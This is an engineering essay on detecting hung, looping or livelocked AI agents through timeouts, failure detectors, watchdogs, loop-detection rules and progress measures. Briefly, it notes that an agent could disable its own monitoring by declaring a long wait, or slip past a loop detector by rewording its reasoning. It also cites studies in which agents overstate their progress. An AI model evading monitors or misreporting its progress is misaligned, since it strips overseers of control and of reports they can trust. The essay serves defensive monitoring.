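Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to models from five providers every hour for five days in July 2025, limiting replies to 512 tokens (small pieces of text). One model, Llama-3.1-405B, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to reply. The standard deviation of response time was under 4% of the mean for Gemini-1.5-Pro and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. The figure for Llama-3.1-70B fell to 43% when the requests came from South Carolina instead of Wisconsin. These models are now old, but queues for the provider's processors, one likely cause of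 the variation, can affect new models too.

Call times also vary within a single run. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* that one model call could take 30 times as long as another in the same run of a coding agent, depending on how much new text the model read and how much it wrote. Tools add more variation. In an agent that runs machine-learning experiments, the experiments took up 90% of the total time.

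A single time-out will be too short for some calls and far too long for others. It is better to keep separate records of how long calls take for each model, provider and type of command. Streaming also helps, because the gap between pieces of a reply depends much less on the reply's length than the total time does. The wait for the first piece is still hard to predict. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) reports a median wait of 0.52 seconds and a 95th percentile of 12.5 seconds for one server setup, and a median of 63.3 seconds for an overloaded one. A ten-second limit would flag at least 5% of healthy calls on the first setup and more than half on the second.

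### A suspicion level instead of a yes or no

An accrual failure detector outputs a number that rises as the silence continues, and leaves each user to decide what level calls for action. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, built the best-known version. It records the gaps between recent heartbeats, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates

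φ = −log₁₀ P(gap > t)

where t is the time since the last heartbeat. If 10% of healthy gaps last longer than the present wait, φ is 1. At 1% it is 2, and at 0.1% it is 3.

Different thresholds can then trigger different actions. In an example by Hayashibara and colleagues, a master process stops sending new jobs to a worker at a low threshold, gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others at a moderate one, and removes the worker from its list at a high one. Défago and colleagues add that wrongly aborting a task loses more work the longer it has run, which is a good reason to require more evidence before killing an agent that has been working for six hours. The database Cassandra uses such a detector, and according to the University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, detection takes 10 to 15 seconds in practice with a threshold of 5.

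A φ of 2 means that about 1% of healthy calls last this long, not that the agent is 99% likely to have hung. If one call in 1,000 hangs, then out of 100,000 calls, 100 hang and about 1,000 healthy ones also reach φ = 2, so only about one in eleven of the calls that reach this level has hung. Of the calls that reach φ = 3, about half have hung.

The value also depends on the fitted distribution. Hayashibara and colleagues assumed that gaps follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Call times usually have a long tail on the slow side, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time is normal, describes them better. Suppose calls average 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the current call has taken 50 seconds.

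Under the normal distribution, 50 seconds is (50 − 20)/10 = 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a longer call is about 0.0013. Under a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the logarithm of the call time has variance ln(1 + (10/20)²) = 0.223, standard deviation 0.472 and mean ln 20 − 0.223/2 = 2.884. The logarithm of 50 is then (ln 50 − 2.884)/0.472 = 2.18 standard deviations above that mean, and the chance of a call longer than 50 seconds is about 0.015.

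| | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a healthy call lasts over 50 seconds | 0.0013 | 0.015 |
| φ at 50 seconds | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Healthy calls flagged per 1,000, with an alarm at 50 seconds | 1.3 | 15 |
| Wait at which φ reaches 3 | 51 seconds | 77 seconds |

If call durations are lognormal, an operator who assumes they are normal will get about eleven times as many false alarms as expected. The normal curve also implies that 2% of calls take less than zero seconds, which is impossible.

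Even the lognormal may underestimate how often very long times occur. If the times were lognormal, their logarithms would be symmetric around their mean, but in the server setup with the 0.52-second median, the logarithms still had a long tail on the slow side. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) also found a heavier tail than the lognormal's in the length of model replies, which largely determines how long they take to write. The log-t distribution fit those lengths best among several common heavy-tailed distributions.

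In its own test, the original detector raised more false alarms than its formula predicted because it used the wrong curve. Hayashibara and colleagues sent 5.8 million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week, about one every 100 milliseconds. The network lost 0.4% of them, often in bursts, the longest lasting about two minutes. According to the formula, a threshold of 8 should produce one mistake in 100 million, but single lost heartbeats kept causing false alarms until the threshold reached somewhere between 8 and 12. The normal curve described the small delays reasonably well but made no allowance for lost messages. Défago and colleagues describe a variant, κ, that handles such bursts by adding up the missing heartbeats at high levels of suspicion, so the exact shape of the curve hardly matters there.

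With enough data, a monitor can skip the curve and count the share of past healthy calls that lasted longer than the current one. But 1,000 past calls can barely support an estimate of one in 1,000, which is φ = 3. The detector in the Swiss-Japanese test used its last 1,000 heartbeats, which it collected in under two minutes. An agent that takes 30 steps in a run needs more than 30 runs to collect that many, and even more if the monitor keeps a separate record for each type of call. Rare commands will never provide enough data, and for them a fixed limit is better than a φ of 4 calculated from a dozen examples, which implies more precision than the data can support.

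### Which detector works best

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 detectors using four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. They recorded heartbeats for 24 hours in each setting and replayed the same recordings to ten of the detectors. The other three had to run live because they send their own probes or share information with each other. The researchers varied the heartbeat rate, the load on the machines and whether crashes occurred, and measured how often each detector made mistakes and the share of time it was wrong.

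No detector was the most accurate in every comparison. When the time allowed to detect a crash was 500 milliseconds or less, a detector called 2W was the most accurate in 12 of 16 comparisons. Much like the rule above, it predicts when the next heartbeat will arrive and adds a safety margin, but it uses both a long history and the latest heartbeat. The φ detector was the most accurate in some comparisons with shorter limits, but in none with limits of 500 milliseconds or more.

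Faster heartbeats helped only when the time limit for detection was tight. In the recordings without crashes, when the limit was 100 milliseconds, raising the rate from 10 to 100 heartbeats a second cut false alarms from 7.27 to 0.072 per second. When the limit was 500 milliseconds, 10 heartbeats a second did slightly better. An agent's operator usually has minutes to notice a hang, so a process heartbeat every ten seconds is fast enough.

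In one comparison, the machines under the lightest load seemed to do worst when measured by the share of time wrong, but Wang and colleagues traced this to a single gap of 219.7 seconds in a recording where the median gap was 10 milliseconds. The gap hardly affected the number of mistakes, because it counted as only one mistake. Agent logs contain far fewer events, so one provider outage could easily distort a similar comparison. The ranking may also not hold for agents, because their steps don't arrive at regular intervals as these heartbeats did.

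### Watchdogs and health probes

A hardware watchdog is a timer on a separate circuit, often with its own clock, so it keeps counting when the program freezes. If the program doesn't reset the timer before it runs out, the watchdog restarts the processor. If the reset instruction is in a routine that runs automatically every few milliseconds, it can keep resetting the timer while the main program is stuck, just like the background heartbeat thread. The usual advice is to reset the timer in one place in the main loop, after checking that every part of the program has done its work.

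A windowed watchdog also rejects a reset that comes too early. If a loop normally takes 80 milliseconds, the window might open at 50 and close at 120. A reset after 5 milliseconds suggests that the program has skipped its work or is spinning in a small loop that contains the reset instruction.

Agents can also fail this way if the model provider instantly rejects every request and the harness counts each rejection as a step. The log fills with "completed" steps, and an ordinary time-out never expires. A lower limit on the time steps take, such as an alarm after 20 steps in five seconds, would catch this. The limit should cover several steps together, because one very short step can be harmless.

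Agent systems already use simple software watchdogs. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a separate scheduler that checks how long ago the last session was active and restarts sessions that have stalled for longer than their normal period. The scheduler runs outside the agent's loop, so it can still act when the loop is stuck.

Kubernetes checks programs from the outside with probes, such as a request to a web address that the program must answer. If a liveness probe keeps failing, Kubernetes restarts the program's container. If a readiness probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending the program new requests but leaves it running. By default, it probes every ten seconds and acts after three failures in a row.

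A web server inside the harness may keep answering "OK" while the agent's main loop is frozen, so its answer should depend on the age of the last completed step. The readiness and liveness probes need different limits, because a restart can destroy unsaved work. A somewhat overdue step might fail the readiness probe, so that the agent gets no new tasks, but only a step far beyond its limit should fail the liveness probe and trigger a restart.

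### The Agent Status Protocol

A yes-or-no probe can't show that an agent is healthy but waiting for a person's approval, or that its provider has temporarily blocked it for sending too many requests. The Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues published in October 2026 as a draft for discussion, separates these cases. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds and sends small status messages to a server. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. With a ten-second interval, an agent last heard from at 17:01:39 is marked unreachable at 17:02:04. The server removes the mark when it next receives a message from the agent.

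An agent can also declare how long it may go without progress. If the agent has a task marked "working" or "retrying" and its counter of completed work does not rise within that time, the server marks the agent "stalled", even if heartbeats keep arriving. An agent is not allowed to report itself as "stalled" or "unreachable". Tasks that are queued or waiting for input, approval or another agent do not trigger the stall alarm.

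Gosmar and colleagues have not tested the protocol, and it does not fully handle long waits. An agent running a 40-minute command still counts as "working", so a ten-minute stall limit will raise a false alarm. The agent can add a note that it is busy with a tool call, but the note does not affect the alarm.

The stall alarm ignores waiting tasks, so an agent without a deadline could wait forever unnoticed. The protocol lets the agent set a deadline only when a task enters the "working" state, and the deadline keeps running if the task later has to wait. A one-hour deadline meant for the work would therefore expire while the agent waits overnight for approval.

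### Declaring a wait with a deadline

A better arrangement is for the agent to declare each long wait separately, with its own deadline. Consider the six-hour data conversion that defeated a time-out tuned on three-minute test runs. Before starting it, the harness could record the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Waiting for | The data conversion, with its process number |
| Expected duration | 6 hours |
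| Deadline | 8 hours after the start |
| Sign of life | The output file grows at least every 10 minutes |
| If the sign of life stops | Alert the operator |
| At the deadline | Alert the operator, even if the file is still growing |

During the wait, the monitor suspends the normal step time-out but keeps checking the process heartbeat, the sign of life and the deadline. Without the sign of life, nobody would notice until the deadline, almost eight hours later, if the conversion froze after five minutes. Some waits, such as waiting for a person to approve a request, produce no sign of life, so the operator can only set a deadline and perhaps send a reminder halfway through.

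The model can estimate how long a command will take, but the harness should record the expected wait and enforce a maximum set by the operator. Otherwise an agent could disable its own monitoring by declaring a week-long wait, either through a bad estimate or to avoid interruption. Extensions also need a limit, because an agent that can renew a wait indefinitely has no deadline. When the command ends, the harness should immediately close the record and restore the normal time-out. Otherwise a hang in the next step could go undetected until the old deadline.

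Waits are common enough to justify this effort. In 178,799 production sessions from a single day, Chang and colleagues found that sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps, neither finished nor computing. Deadlines become more important when agents wait for each other. If agent A has asked agent B a question, and B needs an answer from A before it can reply, both are legitimately waiting and both send healthy heartbeats. An alarm that exempts waiting agents will not go off for them, but if each wait has a deadline, the first one to expire will reveal the deadlock.

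## Detecting an agent that repeats itself

A looping agent keeps resetting the time-outs that catch a hang, and its calls may all succeed. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described an app whose model called the same tool over and over, successfully each time, in some cases for 37 hours. In one day, 83 requests to the model cost more than £400. When the user ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, it finished within seconds.

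A monitor can detect a repeating agent by comparing each step with earlier ones, but it needs a threshold for how similar two steps must be to count as a repeat. A strict threshold misses agents that reword their attempts, and loosening it causes false alarms on agents doing routine work.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a build is running in the background while the test-fixing agent looks for where the login timeout is set. The value is in a server's configuration, outside the repository, so no search of the code will find it.

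| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "session timeout" | No matches |
| 2 | Check the build | Queued |
| 3 | Search for "session_timeout" | No matches |
| 4 | Check the build | Queued |
| 5 | Search for "sessionTimeout" | No matches |
| 6 | Check the build | Compiling |
| 7 | Search for "session expiry" | No matches |
| 8 | Check the build | Finished |
| 9 | Search for "login lifetime" | No matches |
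| 10 | Search for "stay signed in" | No matches |

A good detector would flag the searches and ignore the build checks.

### Identical calls

The simplest detector joins each call's tool name and arguments into one string and reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash. It raises an alarm when the same hash occurs k times among the last N calls. Putting the arguments into a standard form before hashing helps. AtomCode, an open-source coding agent, does this because one model kept sending the same file search with the spaces in different places.

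With N = 10 and k = 3, this rule raises a false alarm at step 6, the third build check. It never flags the searches, because no two are spelled the same way. Koda, another coding agent, acts only on five identical calls in a row, a limit its developers copied from Google's Gemini CLI. A normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers Koda's rule. The example doesn't trigger it either, because the searches keep interrupting the build checks.

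A detector that compares only calls flags a lot of healthy work. Polling a build, retrying after a rate limit and rerunning tests all involve identical calls, and so does paging through results with a "next page" tool that takes no arguments. Qwen Code's developers accepted that their rule would stop a legitimate workflow that needs the same call five times in a row. Other detectors treat polling tools separately. PraisonAI recognizes them by words in their names, such as "status", "check" or "ping". As described, that rule would also match get_shipping_rate, because "shipping" contains "ping", and would miss get_build. A handwritten list of polling tools is safer.

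### Identical calls with identical results

Including the result in the hash, which amounts to the *DeLoop* criterion, removes many of these false alarms. In the example, the build checks return "queued" twice and then two other results, so no hash occurs three times. The coding agent Crush uses this method. Its *loop_detection.go* hashes the tool name, input and output of each of the last ten steps and reports a loop if the same hash occurs more than five times.

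Comparing results can miss repetition when the results differ for irrelevant reasons. Test output often includes running times, and a compiler may print its warnings in a different order each time. *Tool-loop detection*, the documentation for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, describes one remedy. Its detector ignores the duration, process number, session number and working directory when comparing shell commands.

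AtomCode blocks an agent's third identical call if the first two had the same output, and the sixth regardless of output. The developers added these limits after an agent ran the same compiler check 22 times. The second limit catches loops whose output varies slightly, but it also blocks the sixth check on a service that is slowly starting up.

Repeated test runs need another exception, because an agent can make three sensible edits and get the same test failure after each. AtomCode resets its counts whenever an edit succeeds, but only its four editing tools trigger the reset. If the agent changes a file through a shell command, the old counts remain, and AtomCode may block the next test run even though the code has changed.

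OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, turns its detector on by default. It checks everything since the user's last message and reports a loop after four identical pairs of action and result, or after three identical actions that end in errors. Two actions match only if the tool, the content and the model's stated reasoning are the same, so an agent can escape detection by giving a newly worded reason for each repeat. The rule can also misfire. In the documentation's demonstration, the user asks the agent to list a directory five times, and the detector reports it as stuck after the fourth.

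OpenClaw allows many more repeats. It keeps the last 30 calls, warns after 10 identical ones and blocks after 20 if the results are identical too. These checks are off by default because, according to the documentation, the most capable models rarely need them. A narrower check stays on for cases where the history grows too long and the harness shortens it and tries again. The agent may then resume the loop that filled the history, so OpenClaw stops the run if the agent makes three identical calls with identical results right after the shortening.

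The rules of five deployed detectors differ widely:

| Detector | Identical calls | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4 with the same result, or 3 that end in errors | Two action-result pairs that alternate for 6 cycles; 3 agent messages in a row without user input; repeated errors about the length of the history |
| OpenClaw | Warning at 10; block at 20 if the results match | Separate checks for polling and alternation; 10 calls to an unavailable tool; a general stop at 30 calls without progress; 3 identical calls and results after the harness shortens the history |
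| AtomCode | Blocks the 3rd if the results match, and the 6th in any case | Resets the counts after a new edit |
| Crush | More than 5 of the last 10 steps, with the same result | None |
| Gemini CLI | 5 in a row | Repeated sentences in the model's text, which Google (2025) lists among the service's tasks; a check by a second model in long runs |

### Alternation and longer cycles

Counting how often each step occurs can miss an agent that alternates between two steps. Crush raises an alarm only when a step occurs more than five times in a ten-step window. In a perfect alternation, each step occurs exactly five times, so the alarm never goes off.

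AtomCode has a similar gap. Suppose an agent makes an edit, runs the tests, undoes the edit, runs the tests and starts again. Every edit clears the counts, including the record of the opposite edit, so the next edit looks new and clears them again. The loop can continue until some other limit stops it. The OpenHands rule for two alternating pairs also misses this loop, because the cycle has four steps.

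A more general method compares every step with the one p steps earlier, for each p up to some maximum. If hₜ is the hash of step t, a cycle of length p has occurred m times when hₜ = hₜ₋ₚ for each of the last (m − 1)·p steps. Three rounds of the four-step edit-and-undo cycle take 12 steps and produce eight matches in a row.

A single varying step breaks this pattern, so a monitor could require only, say, 90% of steps to match. The share of matches at each distance p is a simple form of autocorrelation, which measures how closely a sequence resembles a shifted copy of itself. *Autocorrelation-Based Detection of Infinite Loops at Runtime* (Ibing, Kirsch and Panny) applies this idea to ordinary programs, using the sequence of addresses a program jumps to as it runs.

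The ten-step example contains no exact cycle, because the wording of the searches changes. A monitor that compared only tool names would find three rounds of "search, check" by step 6. It would also flag any agent that alternates between editing and testing, a common pattern in good programming work. Even exact cycles can be legitimate. An agent that watches an inbox and a calendar all night will make the same two calls and get the same results until something changes.

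### Reworded attempts

A detector has to measure similarity to catch reworded attempts. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, part of a toolkit for scoring recorded runs, compares each piece of model output with the previous one and reports stagnation if their similarity is at least 0.85. The similarity is the higher of two scores. One is the number of adjacent word pairs found in both texts divided by the number found in either. The other is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that match in order and T is the total length of both texts.

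DeepEval applies these scores to the model's text, but treats tool calls with different arguments as different. Applying the character score to consecutive searches in the example gives 0.93 for "session timeout" and "session_timeout", 0.90 for "session_timeout" and "sessionTimeout", 0.57 for "sessionTimeout" and "session expiry", and 0.36 for "session expiry" and "login lifetime". A rule that requires three similar searches in a row would raise an alarm at step 5, and one that requires four would raise none.

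Step 5 is arguably too early, because programmers write the same name in several ways and trying three spellings is good practice. The score is also wrong for paging, since two requests that differ only in whether they fetch page 2 or page 3 can easily score 0.96, far higher than the searches that repeat the same idea. According to DeepEval's documentation, the method misses texts with the same meaning but different words.

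lean_ctx's *loop_detection.rs* has a rule made for searches. It counts how many earlier searches contain the new one, are contained in it or begin with the same root. By step 7 there are three, enough for a block at the strictest setting the code allows, but "login lifetime" shares nothing with the earlier searches and starts again from zero. The rule has no minimum length for a match, so a search for "id" counts as similar to searches for "width" and "provider". lean_ctx also caps the total number of searches in a period, whatever their wording. A cap of five would stop the agent at step 10, but it would also stop an agent exploring an unfamiliar code base.

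A detector can also ignore the arguments and compare only the tool and the result. Three searches that return "no matches" would then trigger an alarm at step 5, and the build checks would not. But an agent that edits 20 files and gets "ok" each time would look stuck.

AtomCode's developers removed an earlier detector that used loose matching because it flagged too much healthy work. For example, it flagged five different commands on a remote machine, and compiler checks that each showed a different amount of output. The current version has tests that check that neither is flagged again.

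A second language model can judge whether differently worded steps amount to the same attempt. Gemini CLI has such a check, but it mistook batch jobs, such as adding a header to many files, for loops. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, found that the checking model received only the recent turns, without the user's request, and was not told to compare arguments. The fix added the request and an instruction to compare arguments. It also raised the usual interval between checks from 3 turns to 10 and moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40, so the check would never run in the ten-step example. An automated review of the change warned that text in the user's request could now manipulate the checking model.

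### Unchanged files and data

A monitor can compare the results of the agent's steps rather than the steps themselves. It hashes whatever the task is supposed to alter, such as the files in the repository or certain database rows, and raises an alarm if the hash stays the same for N steps. With N = 10, the alarm comes at step 10 of the example.

If the hash included the build's status, the changes at steps 6 and 8 would reset the count, even though the agent didn't cause them. The monitor can also keep all earlier hashes and check whether a new one matches any of them. This catches the edit-and-undo loop, but it can also flag healthy agents that undo failed experiments.

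An agent that spends ten steps reading before its first edit would trigger the same alarm as the agent in the example. The method also can't catch livelock, because even a useless edit prevents the alarm.

| Rule | First alarm in the example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Same call 3 times in 10 steps | Step 6 | False alarm about the build check |
| Same call 5 times in a row | None | Misses the searches |
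| Same call and result 3 times in 10 steps | None | Misses the searches |
| Exact alternation or longer cycle | None | Misses the searches |
| 3 rounds of the same two tool names | Step 6 | Would also flag editing and testing |
| 3 searches in a row with similarity of at least 0.85 | Step 5 | Finds the searches, perhaps too early; would also flag paging |
| Same tool and result 3 times, any arguments | Step 5 | Finds the searches; would also flag batch edits |
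| No file changed in 10 steps | Step 10 | Finds the problem; would also flag long reading |

Every rule that catches the searches also flags some common kind of healthy work, so it makes sense to combine rules. Six searches without a match and no changed file are together stronger evidence than either alone. *Detect off-rail agents*, Camunda's guide for operators of business-process software, notes that many calls to one tool can be legitimate. It recommends looking at the number of calls together with the agent's state, token use and running time.

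### Infinite loops in ordinary programs

Researchers compared program states to find infinite loops long before language-model agents existed. Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues built Jolt, a tool that a user can attach to a frozen program (*Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt*). At the start of each pass through a loop, Jolt records which registers and memory addresses the previous pass wrote to, and the values they hold. If two consecutive records match, it reports an infinite loop.

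Jolt, which detects infinite loops by checking whether a program's state repeats, found seven of eight known infinite loops in five common utilities, each in under 0.6 seconds. Preparing the programs for Jolt slowed them by at most 8.6% in normal use. The loop it missed, in a program that formats source code, added one character to an output buffer on every pass, so the state never repeated. Comparing an agent's complete states would miss loops for the same reason, because the agent's history keeps growing.

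To catch a loop in the search program grep, Carbin and colleagues had to exclude counters inside the printing functions, because these changed on every pass but did not affect whether the loop ended. Ignoring process numbers and durations serves the same purpose in OpenClaw. Jolt can also wrongly report a loop that is waiting for another part of the program to finish and repeatedly checks whether it has, which is the same mistake as flagging an agent's build checks.

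*Looper* (Burnim, Jalbert and colleagues, 2009) can handle loops whose state keeps changing, because it tries to prove that the loop cannot end. One example loop runs while x is not 3 and y is above 0. Each pass replaces x with the last digit of x² + 2 and adds 1 to y. Starting from x = 6 and y = 1, x alternates between 8 and 6 while y keeps growing, so the loop never ends and no state recurs.

Looper monitors two passes through the loop and derives a rule from each. When x is 8 and y is positive, the next pass starts with x = 6 and y still positive. When x is 6, the next pass starts with x = 8. A program that checks logical formulas then confirms that each case always leads to the other, which proves that the loop is infinite.

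Looper proved that all three of its test loops were infinite, including one in the text editor jEdit that kept adding the same empty search result to a list. The prototype slowed programs by a factor of up to 10,000, though Burnim and colleagues expected an optimized version to slow them by a factor of 10 to 100. They report no false warnings, but all three test loops were infinite, so confidence in Looper's warnings comes more from the proofs than from the tests.

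Looper's method and the proof from a repeated state both need exact rules for what happens next, so neither works for a model that samples its replies. A monitor instead has to estimate how likely a repeating agent is to be stuck.

### How many repeats mean that an agent is stuck

Suppose that 5% of agents are stuck before the monitor has seen any repeats. A stuck agent repeats its call every time, while a healthy one has a 30% chance of moving on in each round. After n repeats, a healthy agent will still be repeating with probability 0.7ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the agent is stuck is

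P(stuck) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.7ⁿ)

After four repeats, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.228), or about 18%. After ten, it is about 65%. The first call is not a repeat, so four repeats mean five identical calls. The same formula can be applied to the limits of the deployed detectors:

| Limit | Repeats | Probability that the agent is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| AtomCode blocks the 3rd call | 2 | 10% |
| OpenHands reports 4 calls | 3 | 13% |
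| Gemini CLI acts on 5 calls | 4 | 18% |
| OpenClaw warns at 10 calls | 9 | 57% |
| OpenClaw blocks at 20 calls | 19 | 98% |

Under these assumptions, most alarms at the low limits would be false. That may be acceptable if the harness only refuses one call and tells the model why, as AtomCode does, but such an alarm would be a poor reason to end a long run.

The result depends heavily on the 30%, which varies by type of call. If a healthy agent polling a slow build has only a 5% chance of moving on each round, ten repeats give just an 8% probability that an agent is stuck. If a healthy agent tries something else 90% of the time after a failed edit, two repeats already give 84%. A separate limit for each tool is therefore better than one limit for all. An operator can estimate the figures by counting how often the agent followed a call with an identical one in past successful runs.

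The 5% prior is also uncertain. Nanda and colleagues found loops in about 5% of coding runs at Meta, but that figure counts runs with a loop at any point, while the prior is the share of agents stuck at a given call. Lowering the prior to 0.5% would cut the probability that an agent is stuck after ten repeats from 65% to 15%. The assumption that stuck agents never escape matters less. With the 5% prior and a 2% chance of escape in each round, the probability would fall from 65% to 60%.

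The formula also treats the rounds as independent, which is often wrong. A build that is still running after five checks may just be a long one, so a sixth identical result is weak evidence that the agent is stuck. The true probability then rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

### Finding unbounded loops in source code

Some loops can be found in the code before the agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that checks Python programs built with any of eight agent frameworks. It builds a graph of the model calls, tool calls, retries and handoffs between agents, and looks for loops in the graph. It keeps the loops that repeat costly operations or make the history grow, then checks whether any firm limit applies to them.

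This analysis flagged 340 candidate faults in 6,549 projects. A language model narrowed these to 74, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them, a precision of 91.9%. The other six cases did have a limit, but it was somewhere hard to trace, such as a framework's default setting. The most common faults were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

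IAL-Scan's recall is less certain. Reviewers checked alerts from two other detection methods and found seven real faults that IAL-Scan had missed. The language model's filtering also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

A limit must cover every step of the feedback loop. Suppose a writing agent may take at most 20 turns, and a reviewing agent sends the draft back until it approves. If the writer's count restarts after each rejection, the writer can take 2,000 turns over 100 rejected drafts without exceeding its limit. Only a limit on the number of reviews, total turns or total cost would stop the cycle.

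An exit condition can also fail to stop a loop if it depends on the model's output. When a sample assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty reply from the model, it adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a usable reply, but the code doesn't limit the number of retries.

IAL-Scan deliberately excludes loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the steps. If the agent in the ten-step example had a firm limit of 200 steps, the tool would correctly classify its loop as bounded, even if the agent used all 200 steps to reword the same search.

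## Detecting an agent that is busy but makes no progress

Comparing steps or files can't detect livelock, such as when an agent keeps rewriting auth.ts but the fault is in the test environment. Detecting it requires a measure of progress that doesn't rise just because the agent is active.

### Progress labels and shrinking quantities

Livelock was a problem in communication software long before language models. For example, a sender might transmit a message, time out and resend it forever without any data getting through. The tool Spin explores the states a modelled system can reach and searches for such non-progress cycles, which are infinite executions that never pass through a state labelled as progress.

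The engineer who writes the model decides where the labels go. According to Spin's *progress* manual page, typical places are where a sequence number goes up or a receiver accepts valid data. If the label is on "receiver accepts data", Spin reports the endless resending as a non-progress cycle, but if it is on "sender transmits", the same cycle counts as progress and Spin reports nothing. Engineers sometimes deliberately label message loss as progress to hide the uninteresting cycles in which the network loses every message.

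Spin also treats the whole system as making progress whenever any one of its processes is at a progress label. Measuring a team of agents this way would let one productive agent hide a stuck one, so each agent needs its own measure.

Programmers make a similar choice when they prove that a program must end. They look for a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through the loop and can't go below zero. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with the smaller one and the remainder after division. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0). The second number falls on every pass, so the loop must end. The halting problem is undecidable, so no general method can find such a quantity for every program that ends.

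An agent's remaining work doesn't always shrink from one step to the next, because the agent may discover new sub-tasks or make a necessary edit that breaks tests. A practical rule is therefore weaker than a proof and requires only that the measure of remaining work reach a new best at least once every N steps.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Where it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
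| Tests passing | Fixing bugs in code that has tests | It stays flat while the agent investigates |
| Records that pass validation | Data entry and migration | It misses errors that the validation rules don't cover |
| Open sub-tasks | Long jobs with a written plan | The agent can close or split items without doing any work |
| Milestones, such as reproducing the bug | Tasks with known stages | Healthy agents can go a long time between milestones |
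| Type of error | Debugging | A new error isn't always closer to a solution |

A count of passing tests can hide changes, because the total stays the same when one test starts passing and another starts failing. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, avoids this by running the test suite on every version of the solution that the agent saves and comparing the results test by test. It classifies such a swap as "churn" and reserves "stuck" for cases where some tests fail and no result has changed.

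A monitor also has to distinguish failing tests from tests that never ran. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried eight times to run a set of tests with a command that couldn't find them. It then switched to the project's own test script, and all 31 tests passed. If a monitor had scored each of the eight attempts as zero, it would have wrongly reported that the code was failing. It would have been right to record "no result" for each attempt and separately limit how long the agent could go without a test result.

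*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) tracks milestones by recording the first step at which each event occurs, judged against reference points that come with the benchmark. Real tasks don't come with reference points, so the operator has to write the milestones. For a bug fix, the milestones might be reproducing the failure, first editing the faulty function, and getting the target test to pass.

*CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging GPU code, reports no progress if the error's category and main message stay the same over several attempts. It also reports stagnation if the category changes at least three times in the last five attempts, because an agent that keeps replacing one kind of error with another may not be getting closer to a fix.

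### Why the agent shouldn't measure its own progress

Asking an agent how far it has got is easy but unreliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents label each message with the current stage of the task, then compared the labels with the state of the test environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed, so a monitor using them would often have flagged healthy agents as stuck. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time mid-task, but only 48% to 64% of the time once the task was complete.

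Agents can also overstate their progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent worked in cycles on an open-ended task, and simulated users determined how well it was doing. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse.

A second model, used as a judge, wasn't much help even though it read the agent's full output, its changes and the earlier verdicts. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a different task, where the output showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge stopped accepting false progress. The judge needed to see the evidence of success. For a coding task, that evidence may be in the test results, but for a task such as attracting more users, the monitor has to query the usage data itself.

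### When a healthy agent's numbers get worse

Suppose the three failing tests need to control the time, so the agent has to add a clock as an input to a function in auth.ts. The code calls this function in 38 places, and none of the project's 120 tests can run until the agent updates every call. Suppose also that the agent works well throughout.

| Step | Work so far | Tests passing | Compiler errors |
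|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 117 | 0 |
| 5 | Changed the function | 0 | 38 |
| 12 | Updated the calls in the login code | 0 | 24 |
| 20 | Updated the calls in the admin pages | 0 | 9 |
| 26 | Updated the remaining calls | 104 | 0 |
| 33 | Corrected the time zone in several calls | 115 | 0 |
| 38 | Corrected the test setup | 120 | 0 |

The number of passing tests stays below its starting value until almost the end. A rule that requires a new high every 30 steps would raise a false alarm at step 30. A rule that counts any rise as progress would avoid this false alarm, because the count goes from 0 to 104 at step 26. But it would never catch an agent that breaks the code and repairs it every 20 steps.

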